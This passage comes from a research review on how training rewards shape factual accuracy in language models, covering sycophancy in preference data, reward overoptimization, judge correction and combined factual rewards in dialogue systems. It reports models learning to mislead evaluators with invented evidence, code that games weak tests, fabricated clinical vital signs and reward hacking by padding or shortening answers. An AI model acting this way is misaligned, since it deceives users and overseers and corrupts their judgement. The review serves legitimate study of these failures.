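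The experiment used one small model, one kind of problem and 100 training steps, and the prompt did not state the penalty. A larger model that can better predict which of its answers are right might abstain more selectively. But the penalty at which this model stopped answering is close to the 9 points that Kalai and colleagues use for a 90% threshold, so a penalty that makes sense in an exam can be a poor choice for a training reward. The penalty threshold also depends on the questions. If a model is right on 20% of a set of obscure biographical questions, the threshold would be only 0.25. Nobody has tested whether the rule carries over to such questions, but if it does, even the common penalty of one point per error could teach the model to abstain on the 20% that it can answer.

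## What human preference judgements reward

The penalties in the last section require a grader that knows the right answer. Preference rewards are based instead on people's choices between answers, and people often choose without looking anything up. What a model learns from these rewards therefore depends on how well people can tell a true answer from a false one that sounds plausible.

### What the comparison data favour

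Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of a dataset published by Anthropic. People had marked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, concision and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

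$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward written as a weighted sum of human-readable features. It predicted 71.3% of the held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

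People were more likely to prefer an answer that was truthful or that agreed with the user. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, though its rank varied with the analysis. In the main results, agreement ranked first and an authoritative tone a close second, ahead of truthfulness, which suggests that people reward confident wording in itself. But GPT-4 assigned all the feature labels and nobody checked the facts, so the truthfulness label partly reflects what looked true to GPT-4.

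No feature shifted an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training magnifies small preferences. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with β = 0.1, this lead multiplies an answer's odds by e^2.4, about 11. Training magnifies the preference for truthful answers in the same way, so it matters most whether people prefer truth or agreement when the two conflict.

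### When the false answer is the convincing one

Sharma and colleagues set up that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user states one, for example that the sun looks yellow from space, and asks for a comment. The researchers compared a persuasive answer that agrees with the user to two kinds of correction, one that merely disagrees ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") and one that explains the mistake.

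The reward model used to train Claude 2, a 2023 model, scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about how it treats truth, since the bare correction gives the user almost no information. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it still scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 itself rated as likely to be true. The researchers had favoured the falsehood by picking each agreeing answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 45% is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate for ordinary conversations, although reward training also searches for high-scoring answers.

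Five crowd workers judged each of the same pairs without internet access. They mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so a wish to be flattered cannot explain their errors. They could not always tell whether a good argument supported a true claim or a false one.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, generating up to 32 ordinary answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and keeping the one with the highest score. This reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing a factual answer to suit the user's guess, and going along with a user who attributes a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model more often accepted the wrong poet and more often praised arguments the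 user said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training contributed to it.

The reward model's limits were clearest when the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and then used the reward model to try to filter out the falsehoods. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers it selected from 4,096 attempts were still sycophantic. A selector that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model favoured truth on average, but it missed many errors that a better signal would have caught.

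### Does reward training make errors harder to catch?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on a model's answers before and after reward training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks on which the right answer was known:

- **QuALITY:** the model answers a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Earlier evaluators, working without a time limit, had established the correct option.
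- **APPS:** the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for the problem, 34 on average.

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with two different rewards. The task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B when its programs passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

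The evaluators worked for 150 hours in total. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

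Reward training barely changed how often the models were correct, but human evaluators approved of their answers more often. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
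| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. The QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the rise. It also did not come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model.

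The QuALITY model invented supporting evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model could switch from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and its inventions were more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the fuller set of tests.

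As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Other researchers later inspected the released code and concluded that the experiment was much less typical of RLHF than Wen and colleagues had claimed. In both QuALITY settings, the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether the argument was true. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the passage. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Under these conditions, the model could not learn to answer correctly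 and could raise its reward only by making its arguments more convincing. The critics also noticed that the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then re-ran the QuALITY experiment with the general reward. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Their new prompts also told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too.

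Another run kept the new model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to learn, but the new model or prompts must account for part of the difference. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the task-specific setting. They found milder problems on APPS. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not run a corrected version.

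Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that a judge without the passage imitates realistic supervision, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They pointed out that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such, and that popular training software commonly shortens texts. They accepted that it is debatable where "unintended" behaviour begins.

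This dispute does not undermine the measurements of the human evaluators. People who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the model had trained against a judge that could not check its claims. But the 24-point figure is not a sound estimate of what ordinary RLHF does, since a competent developer would normally give the text to both the dialogue model and the reward model. For questions without a source text, though, the flawed set-up is closer to normal practice than the critics allow. A reward model that scores two biographies of Tarrow has no encyclopedia entry to consult, and a dialogue model that never learned the facts cannot become accurate through practice. The corrected experiment suggests that a preference reward can teach accuracy when both models have the evidence, while the original shows that training can lead people to accept more wrong answers when neither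 model has it.

### How quality falls while the score rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

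Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. The gold score R followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score rises with d at first, then falls once the second term grows faster than the first, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers than that would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

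The fall in the gold score requires errors other than simple random noise in the proxy, such as a group of unusual answers that the proxy greatly overrates and that only strong optimisation reaches. If the proxy equalled the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the average gold gain would be the proxy gain multiplied by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy would be expected to score 1 point above average on the gold score, so more optimisation would always help a little.

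Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but the gold score depended only on the distance. The penalty therefore had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

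The gold model was trained on human preferences, so these curves measure how far a proxy diverges from human approval, not whether people approve of what is true. If raters like confident inventions, the gold score rewards them too. A developer who stops optimizing exactly when the gold score peaks avoids over-optimizing the proxy but does nothing to correct raters' preference for such inventions.

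*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve, so dropping the separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. In the same experiments, a correction for answer length, a well-known bias of preference data, changed the trade-off between win rate and distance but did not stop the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

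Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, the role of the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can improve the average reward by more than

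$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The minimum combines two separate limits. The first is that a policy that stays within K of its starting point can gain at most s√(2K), however good its information is. The second comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of m normal draws is only about s√(2 log m) above the average. Moving the policy further than about log(pM) therefore means relying on the proxy to score answers it has no data on.

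Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that it explained 97–99% of the variation. When data are the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a tenth. Their theory also allows for random mistakes in the labels, which average out, but a preference for authoritative wording that most raters share would not. With more comparisons from the same raters, a proxy would learn that preference more precisely.

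### Correcting the judge before training on it

Sharma and colleagues tested a simple remedy that changes the reward model's input but not the model itself. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-n selection gave less sycophantic answers with this addition than without it. On the misconceptions, it still fell well short of a selector that always prefers the truth, so the reward model's limited ability was part of the problem.

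Developers can also have experts check some answers and correct the reward accordingly. The difficulty is choosing which answers to check. If the judge overrates something that the model rarely does, a sample of ordinary answers will seldom contain it, and training will later make it common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a method called envelope sampling:

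1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw answers from this copy, giving extra weight to those it considers unlikely.
3. Have experts label the selected answers, and correct the judge where it disagrees with them.
4. Train the original model against the corrected judge.

The extra weight comes from asking how probable each answer could become if the judge is wrong by a limited amount. Let q be the answer's probability under the copy, and suppose that the judge's score for any answer is off by at most m. In the worst case the answer deserves m more and every other answer m less, which multiplies its odds by e^(2m/β). Its weight is therefore

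$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,e^{-2m/\beta}}$$

and dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the sampling probabilities. With β = 0.25, m = 0.5 and two possible answers, one that the copy gives 1% of the time makes up 26% of the labelled sample. The experiments used a variant that also limits the typical size of the judge's error. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that such a sample minimises an upper bound on the loss from training against an imperfectly corrected judge, provided the judge's errors really are within the assumed limits. They concede that developers usually cannot verify this.

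The method was tested on factual questions for which the user suggests a wrong answer. The answering model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a checked piece of evidence in its prompt and had to choose between the correct answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time. The same model acted as judge and was instructed to give a bonus for agreeing with the user, even when the user was mistaken. The table gives the error rate after optimisation with β = 0.25, using 256 labels to correct the judge.

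| Answers chosen for labelling | Error rate after optimisation |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| Samples from the original model | 33.5% |
| Samples from the copy trained against the judge | 4.8% |
| Envelope samples | 2.1% |

Labels on the original model's answers were mostly wasted, because 97% of those answers were correct and the judge's errors were on the other 3%. Collecting a label for every answer to the 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

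This experiment isolates the choice of labels. The researchers calculated the optimised probabilities from the exact solution, without training a model. Each label corrected the judge only for one answer to one question, and they measured the error rate on the same questions. The result therefore shows that the method finds a judge's errors quickly, but not that the corrected judge would do better on new questions. Because the judge followed an instruction to reward agreement, the 37.7% does not measure how sycophantic ordinary reward models are.

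A second experiment, on fabrication, did involve training. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge based on Qwen3-8B scored them for completeness. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented values, and the judge gave it full marks. In an earlier run with Qwen2.5 models, training against the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with a substantive fabrication from 71.9% to 90.3%, and the share with at least three invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%.

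To correct the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The note-writing model then trained with DPO on pairs ranked by the new judge. Before training, 1.6% of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 128 updates, the figure was 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model and 1.0% when they were envelope samples. The 19.8% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.7% to 42.2%, because it rests on three runs that differed widely. Overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with the original model's notes and stayed about level, at 0.658, with envelope samples. Using envelope samples prevented damage here but did not make the notes clearly better than they were before training.

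The weighting step may not be needed for this kind of error. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled plain samples from the copy trained against the judge. After 64 updates, only 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the original model's samples. In simulations, the weighting helped when a judge overrated several rare faults to different degrees, because the copy then produced mainly the most overrated fault, which hid the others.

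Both versions depend on labels that are better than the judge's own. In the clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels with access to the transcript, and no physician checked them.

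## Dialogue experiments that combine preference and factual rewards

Developers can also leave the preference reward unchanged and add a separate factual reward. They then have to decide how much a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Researchers have tried several rules for this since 2020, and each leaves the model a different way to raise its score without becoming more truthful.

### Staying in character

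Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, worked with PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which crowd workers played characters described by four or five short facts. A dialogue model trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent replies but sometimes contradicted its character, for example by giving its age as 50 when the character was 40. The researchers trained it further on a weighted sum of four scores:

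$$R=0.40\,R_1+0.16\,R_2+0.22\,R_3+0.22\,R_4$$

- **R₁, consistency:** a classifier estimates, for each persona fact, how likely the reply is to agree with it and how likely to contradict it. The score is the average probability of agreement minus twice the average probability of contradiction.
- **R₂, coherence:** how similar the reply is in meaning to the other speaker's last message.
- **R₃, fluency:** how probable the reply is under a language model trained on dialogue.
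- **R₄, variety:** the share of words that do not simply repeat the word before.

This reward uses its last three scores, rather than human comparisons, as a proxy for what people like about a reply. Mesgar and colleagues chose the score weights that made the model's replies share the most words with human-written ones on held-out conversations.

The other scores were necessary. When the researchers used the consistency score alone, a model playing someone who likes hunting answered "how are you doing?" with the word "hunting" repeated five times. The classifier checked whether a reply agreed with the persona but did not see the question. The table shows results for some of the scores used alone. The same classifier produced the agreement and contradiction figures, which are percentages of all pairs of a persona fact and a reply.

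| Reward | Agrees with the fact | Contradicts it | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 34.0% | 1.4% | 36.2% |
| Fluency only | 0.5% | 0.2% | 12.2% |
| Variety only | 3.5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| All four | 14.1% | 1.3% | 9.6% |

The model trained with the fluency reward produced the fewest contradictions because it hardly mentioned its persona. Counting errors alone would have made it look like the most truthful of the four.

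Seven people then compared the imitation-trained model with the reward-trained one on 100 conversations. The share of replies they judged consistent rose from 43.7% to 52.7%, and the share they judged contradictory fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. Their ratings of coherence and grammar also rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.50 out of 5, so the gain in consistency did not make the replies less readable. The reward did not cover some of the remaining contradictions, because the judges also counted contradictions of the earlier conversation, which the classifier did not check.

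Summing the scores also lets true statements offset false ones. With five persona facts, a clear contradiction lowers the reward by 0.40 × 2/5, or 0.16, and each clear agreement raises it by 0.08. A reply that gets two facts right and one wrong therefore scores the same on consistency as a reply that mentions none. Better wording can also offset a contradiction, because fluency and variety together can add up to 0.44. In the human evaluation, the reward-trained model gave a contradictory reply in 14.8% of the conversations in which the original model had replied consistently. Mesgar and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have made mistakes or that the other scores may have outweighed its score.

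### A factual reward without a preference reward

*Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called reinforcement learning for factual consistency (RLFC), which left out the other scores and relied on a KL term to keep replies natural. The models, three sizes of GPT-2, received a passage of background knowledge along with the conversation. The reward came from a classifier, trained on three sets of human labels, that judged whether the reply was consistent with the passage.

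On Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, the share of factually correct replies from the middle-sized model rose from 40.2% to 44.4%. A classifier judged correctness, and the researchers had fine-tuned it on the same labelled datasets as the reward classifier, so the two probably share some errors. The score on a more independent test, which turns the reply into questions and checks whether the passage gives the same answers, rose from 76.1 to 80.3. Human raters found 69% of replies factually correct, up from 65%. On a second dataset of conversations about films, they found 74% correct, up from 69%. They rated only 100 replies per dataset, so each percentage has a standard error of nearly five points. All the measures rose, but the human ratings alone would not establish an improvement.

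Reinforcement learning was not clearly better than a simpler alternative in the same paper. Xue and colleagues added layers to the network and trained them, without a reward, to reproduce the names, dates and other entities in the passage. Human raters judged 68% and 73% of the resulting model's replies correct.

Xue and colleagues report that RLFC harmed dialogue quality. In their results, this appears mainly in the smallest model on Wizard of Wikipedia, whose replies became less similar to human-written ones. On the film conversations, similarity to human replies rose for all three models.

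These measures can miss replies that don't answer the question, as an example from Xue and colleagues shows. A user asks what type of music was coming out in the 1980s. According to the passage, disco gave way to dance-pop and related styles early in that decade. The original model answered disco. After RLFC, the model replied that disco had been the most popular music before the 1980s. Xue and colleagues count this as a correction. The reply agrees with the passage but does not answer the question. The reward could not reflect this failure because the classifier received only the passage and the reply.

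### People judging answers beside evidence

Both classifiers compare a reply with supplied text, but when a user asks an open question, the system has to find the evidence itself. In 2021 and 2022, researchers trained models to do this and asked people to judge the answers with the evidence beside them. OpenAI's WebGPT could scroll through web pages, follow links and show raters excerpts. DeepMind's GopherCite selected a passage from a longer document to support its answer to a single question. DeepMind then extended the approach to conversations by training Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue model described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022).

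Sparrow could write a query for Google Search, read a fragment of about 500 characters from one result, and reply. Raters saw the fragment next to the reply. Before picking the best of several replies, usually four, they judged whether each was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. The preference reward model was trained to predict their choices and also their judgements of support. Evidence therefore influenced the preference reward, but the training reward had no separate term for it.

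Other people tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules. Most concerned harm or pretending to be human, but one required statements that "could plausibly be true". A second reward model learned to predict violations. The reward for a reply s in a conversation c was

$$R(s|c)=\tilde R_{\mathrm{pref}}(s|c)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}(s|c)-\big(\beta T+\gamma\,\mathbb 1[\text{invalid}]\big)$$

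where n is the number of rules, T is the length of the reply, and the last term is a large penalty for wrongly formatted replies. The tilde means that the training program rescales each score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise the score with the widest range would dominate the sum.

Because the rule scores are averaged, breaking one rule lowers the total reward only slightly. A reply that falls three standard deviations below normal on one of the 23 rules loses 3/23, or 0.13, and a preference score 0.13 standard deviations higher offsets the loss. *AutoRule* (2025) describes a recent version of this sum, in which a language model marks each rule as satisfied or not and the training program adds the average to a preference score. Satisfying every rule then adds as much reward as one point of preference score. Neither sum includes a check of the reply's claims against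 outside evidence.

Even so, the rule scores had an effect in Sparrow's training. When the model was trained with the preference reward alone, raters liked its replies much better than the original model's, but people who probed it got it to break rules more often. Adding the rule scores and training on hostile questions produced the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred the replies to the original model's. The final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations.

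The final system also had help after training. It generated eight replies, half of them with evidence, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

$$P\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}r_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here P is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the reply to an average one, and r_i is the predicted chance that the reply follows rule i. Unlike addition, multiplication makes the whole score zero if any r_i is zero, but the nth root reduces the penalty when r_i is small but not zero. If a reply has a 1% chance of following one rule and is certain to follow the other 22, the second factor is still 0.82. That reply scores higher than an average reply that breaks no rule if its P exceeds 61%.

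Much of the improvement in evidence comes from choosing among several replies. The table shows how often raters found replies with evidence both plausible and supported.

| System | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, always searches | 61% |
| Prompted model, best of eight | 71% |
| Model trained to imitate preferred replies, best of eight | 76% |
| Reward-trained model, best of two | 68% |
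| Reward-trained model, best of eight | 78% |

Reward training scored two points higher than imitation, a difference within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning may have helped, but the often quoted 78% provides little evidence about whether it did.

Reward training also seems to have made the model less likely to abstain. Glaese and colleagues tested it on questions about people that the accompanying text did not answer, so "I don't know" was correct. Its average score for answering in line with stereotypes rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and they attribute much of the rise to fewer abstentions.

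### Why a supporting quotation is not enough

Raters marked a reply as supported when they found the quotation convincing, and their instructions did not ask them to look for other sources. To measure truth more directly, some of the researchers checked the claims in 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's factual replies as true and about 80% as at least mostly true, while they rated 44% of the prompted model's as true. Search and training on evidence together probably made the replies more accurate. Glaese and colleagues add that people who look for false replies can easily find them.

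A quotation can mislead because the page it comes from is wrong. If a genealogy site wrongly lists Edwin Tarrow as a knight, a reply that quotes the site is fully supported but false. Sparrow's developers neither assessed the reliability of sources nor blocked internet forums in general. The model often found persuasive pages for medical and financial claims, and training did not make it better at following the rule against medical advice. A 500-character fragment can also omit the sentence that qualifies or withdraws the claim. Conversely, the method counts a true statement as unsupported when no single fragment confirms it.

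People may also prefer a system whose answers are less often well supported. On 121 questions, raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet in direct comparisons, they preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

### A factual penalty with a gate

Automatic fact checkers have since taken over checking individual claims. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter medical dialogue model from the Chinese company Baichuan. A language model grades each answer against weighted criteria, such as following clinical guidelines, to produce a task reward between 0 and 1. This serves as the preference reward, though it reflects written criteria instead of people's choices. A separate checker splits the answer into atomic claims, searches medical sources, and labels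 each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

The company's previous model had trained mainly on such criteria. Once it satisfied the common ones, it looked for extra points by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of fabrication. The obvious remedy is to subtract the share of unsupported claims, multiplied by a fixed weight. Dou and colleagues describe two forms of reward hacking that this invites:

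- **Dilution:** the model adds true but unimportant statements. If 2 of 10 claims are false, ten more true ones halve the penalty, and both errors are still there.
- **Conservatism:** the model shortens its answers to avoid the penalty, and loses useful content and reasoning with it.

Against dilution, they merge claims that have nearly the same meaning and give each remaining claim k a weight w_k. The factual reward is

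$$R_{\mathrm{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k\,u_k}{\sum_k w_k+\epsilon}$$

where u_k is 0 for a supported claim and 1 for a refuted or uncertain one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight is the claim's highest similarity in meaning to any sentence of the answer. Dou and colleagues intend it to make errors in a core diagnosis cost more than errors in side remarks.

The formula stops a model from padding its answer with paraphrases, but it probably does little more. A trivial true claim that has its own sentence will closely match that sentence and so receive a high weight. Ten different trivial truths would still roughly halve the penalty. The similarity measure reflects how directly the answer states a claim, not how much the claim matters to a patient.

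Against conservatism, the penalty passes through a gate that depends on the task reward:

$$R=R_{\mathrm{task}}+\lambda\,R_{\mathrm{fact}},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\mathrm{task}}-0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

The gate λ is below 0.01 at a task reward of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and above 0.99 at 0.95. The penalty for false claims is therefore close to zero for an answer that does poorly on the criteria and applies in full to a very good one. This is meant to let the model learn to reason well before it is penalized for errors.

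The gate can lower an answer's total reward when its task reward rises, a side effect that Dou and colleagues do not discuss. For example, if an answer with 20% unsupported claims goes from a task reward of 0.80 to 0.90, its total reward falls from 0.785 to 0.715, because the penalty grows faster than the task reward. In the middle of the gate, this happens whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims are unsupported. A model that leaves that many errors in its answer could therefore score higher by not improving the rest of it.

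The reported results are nevertheless good. The table compares the final model with a version trained without the factual reward. HealthBench grades medical answers against physicians' criteria.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Final model | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

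Refuted claims fell by nearly half, with a loss of about one point. In a smaller comparison from a common starting point, training on the task reward alone raised the hallucination rate, which counts an uncertain claim as half an error, to about 8%. A fixed penalty lowered the rate but also greatly lowered the HealthBench score. The weighted claims and the gate together reduced the rate to about 3.5% with little loss in score. Dou and colleagues tested these two changes only together, so the experiment does not show which one was responsible.

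The measurement also depends on the training checker. For the test, Dou and colleagues changed only two things: GPT-5 extracted the claims, and the checker ran a new search for each one. The extractor used in training found only about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and stored verdicts could be reused for claims with slightly different doses. A model that learned to exploit those gaps should do worse in the stricter test, so the good result suggests that this model did not. The test cannot reveal errors that both versions of the checker make. Dou and colleagues also report only percentages of claims, not the number of claims per answer, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from fewer false statements and how much from additional true ones.

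They also probed the model's apparent internal beliefs when it made refuted claims. After factual training, 44.9% of refuted claims matched those beliefs, a larger share than before. They conclude that training mainly reduced claims that contradicted the model's internal knowledge and added few new facts. This fits the theoretical result that a reward reweights answers the model could already give. They also describe the remaining errors as "predominantly" honest mistakes, which is harder to accept because fewer than half fall clearly into that group.

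### One pair of answers under different rules

Suppose the model writes two answers about Edwin Tarrow. The plain answer gives the three facts in his encyclopedia entry. The embellished answer adds a knighthood and a defence of three cabinet ministers, so two of its five claims are false. Raters prefer the embellished answer, which gets a preference reward of 0.90, while the plain answer gets 0.70. The sum subtracts α times the share of false claims from the preference reward. That share is 0 for the plain answer and 0.4 for the embellished one. The gate uses the thresholds from Baichuan-M3, with the preference reward in place of the task reward.

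| Rule | Plain answer | Embellished answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, α = 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Embellished |
| Sum, α = 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Plain |
| Gate | 0.70 | 0.53 | Plain |
| Gate, if raters give the embellished answer 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Embellished |

Under the sum, the plain answer wins if the weight α exceeds 0.5, but it would need a higher α to beat an embellishment that raters liked even more. A very high α leads to the conservatism that Dou and colleagues observed. Under the gate, the embellished answer wins precisely when it is less impressive, because at 0.78 it receives only 3% of the penalty.

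The gate is weakest on questions the model cannot answer. Suppose an entirely invented biography gets a preference reward of 0.5 and an abstention gets 0.1. The gate is practically closed at both values, so the invention scores 0.4 points higher. The sum with α = 1 gives the invention −0.5, which is lower than the abstention's score. A gated reward therefore needs another incentive for abstaining, such as a criterion in the task reward that gives credit for admitting ignorance.

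Developers can also avoid adding numbers altogether and combine the training data. With DPO, they can put pairs ranked by people and pairs ranked by a fact checker into one dataset. If the two answers about Tarrow appear in both parts, people's ranking pulls the model towards the embellished answer and the checker's ranking towards the plain one. Let m be the plain answer's lead in DPO's implied reward. If n_f pairs favour the plain answer and n_p pairs favour the embellished one, the loss is lowest when

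$$\sigma(m)=\frac{n_f}{n_f+n_p}$$

With equal numbers of factual and preference pairs, m is zero and the two labels cancel, leaving the reference model's odds unchanged. With three factual pairs for every preference pair, m is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the odds shift toward the plain answer. Changing the ratio of pairs therefore has the same effect as changing α. Unless the developer weights the pairs, training ignores the size of the difference between answers, so a pair in which one answer has a single wrong date counts as much as a pair in which one answer has ten invented facts.

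Using separate data instead of a single reward lets the developer create factual pairs only for prompts that ask for facts, and leave poems and casual conversation to human preference. The two kinds of pair then rarely contradict each other directly. They can still conflict if the model learns to give confident, detailed replies to other prompts and generalises this to the question about Tarrow. Calculations on a single pair cannot predict how strong this effect is.

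### Facts across several turns

All of these experiments apply the factual signal to one reply at a time. In 2020, Mesgar and colleagues named longer conversations as the next step. Sparrow came closer, because its training continued conversations up to 12 messages long, with the model also writing the user's messages. But the preference reward scored only the newest message, and search queries received no reward for leading to a better answer later.

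Baichuan-M3 does learn from whole consultations with a simulated patient, and its method shows how a reward could target a single turn. Each consultation gets an overall score R. A checker then gives every turn j a factor γ_j, which is 1 for an acceptable turn and lower for a faulty one. The advantage of the turn is

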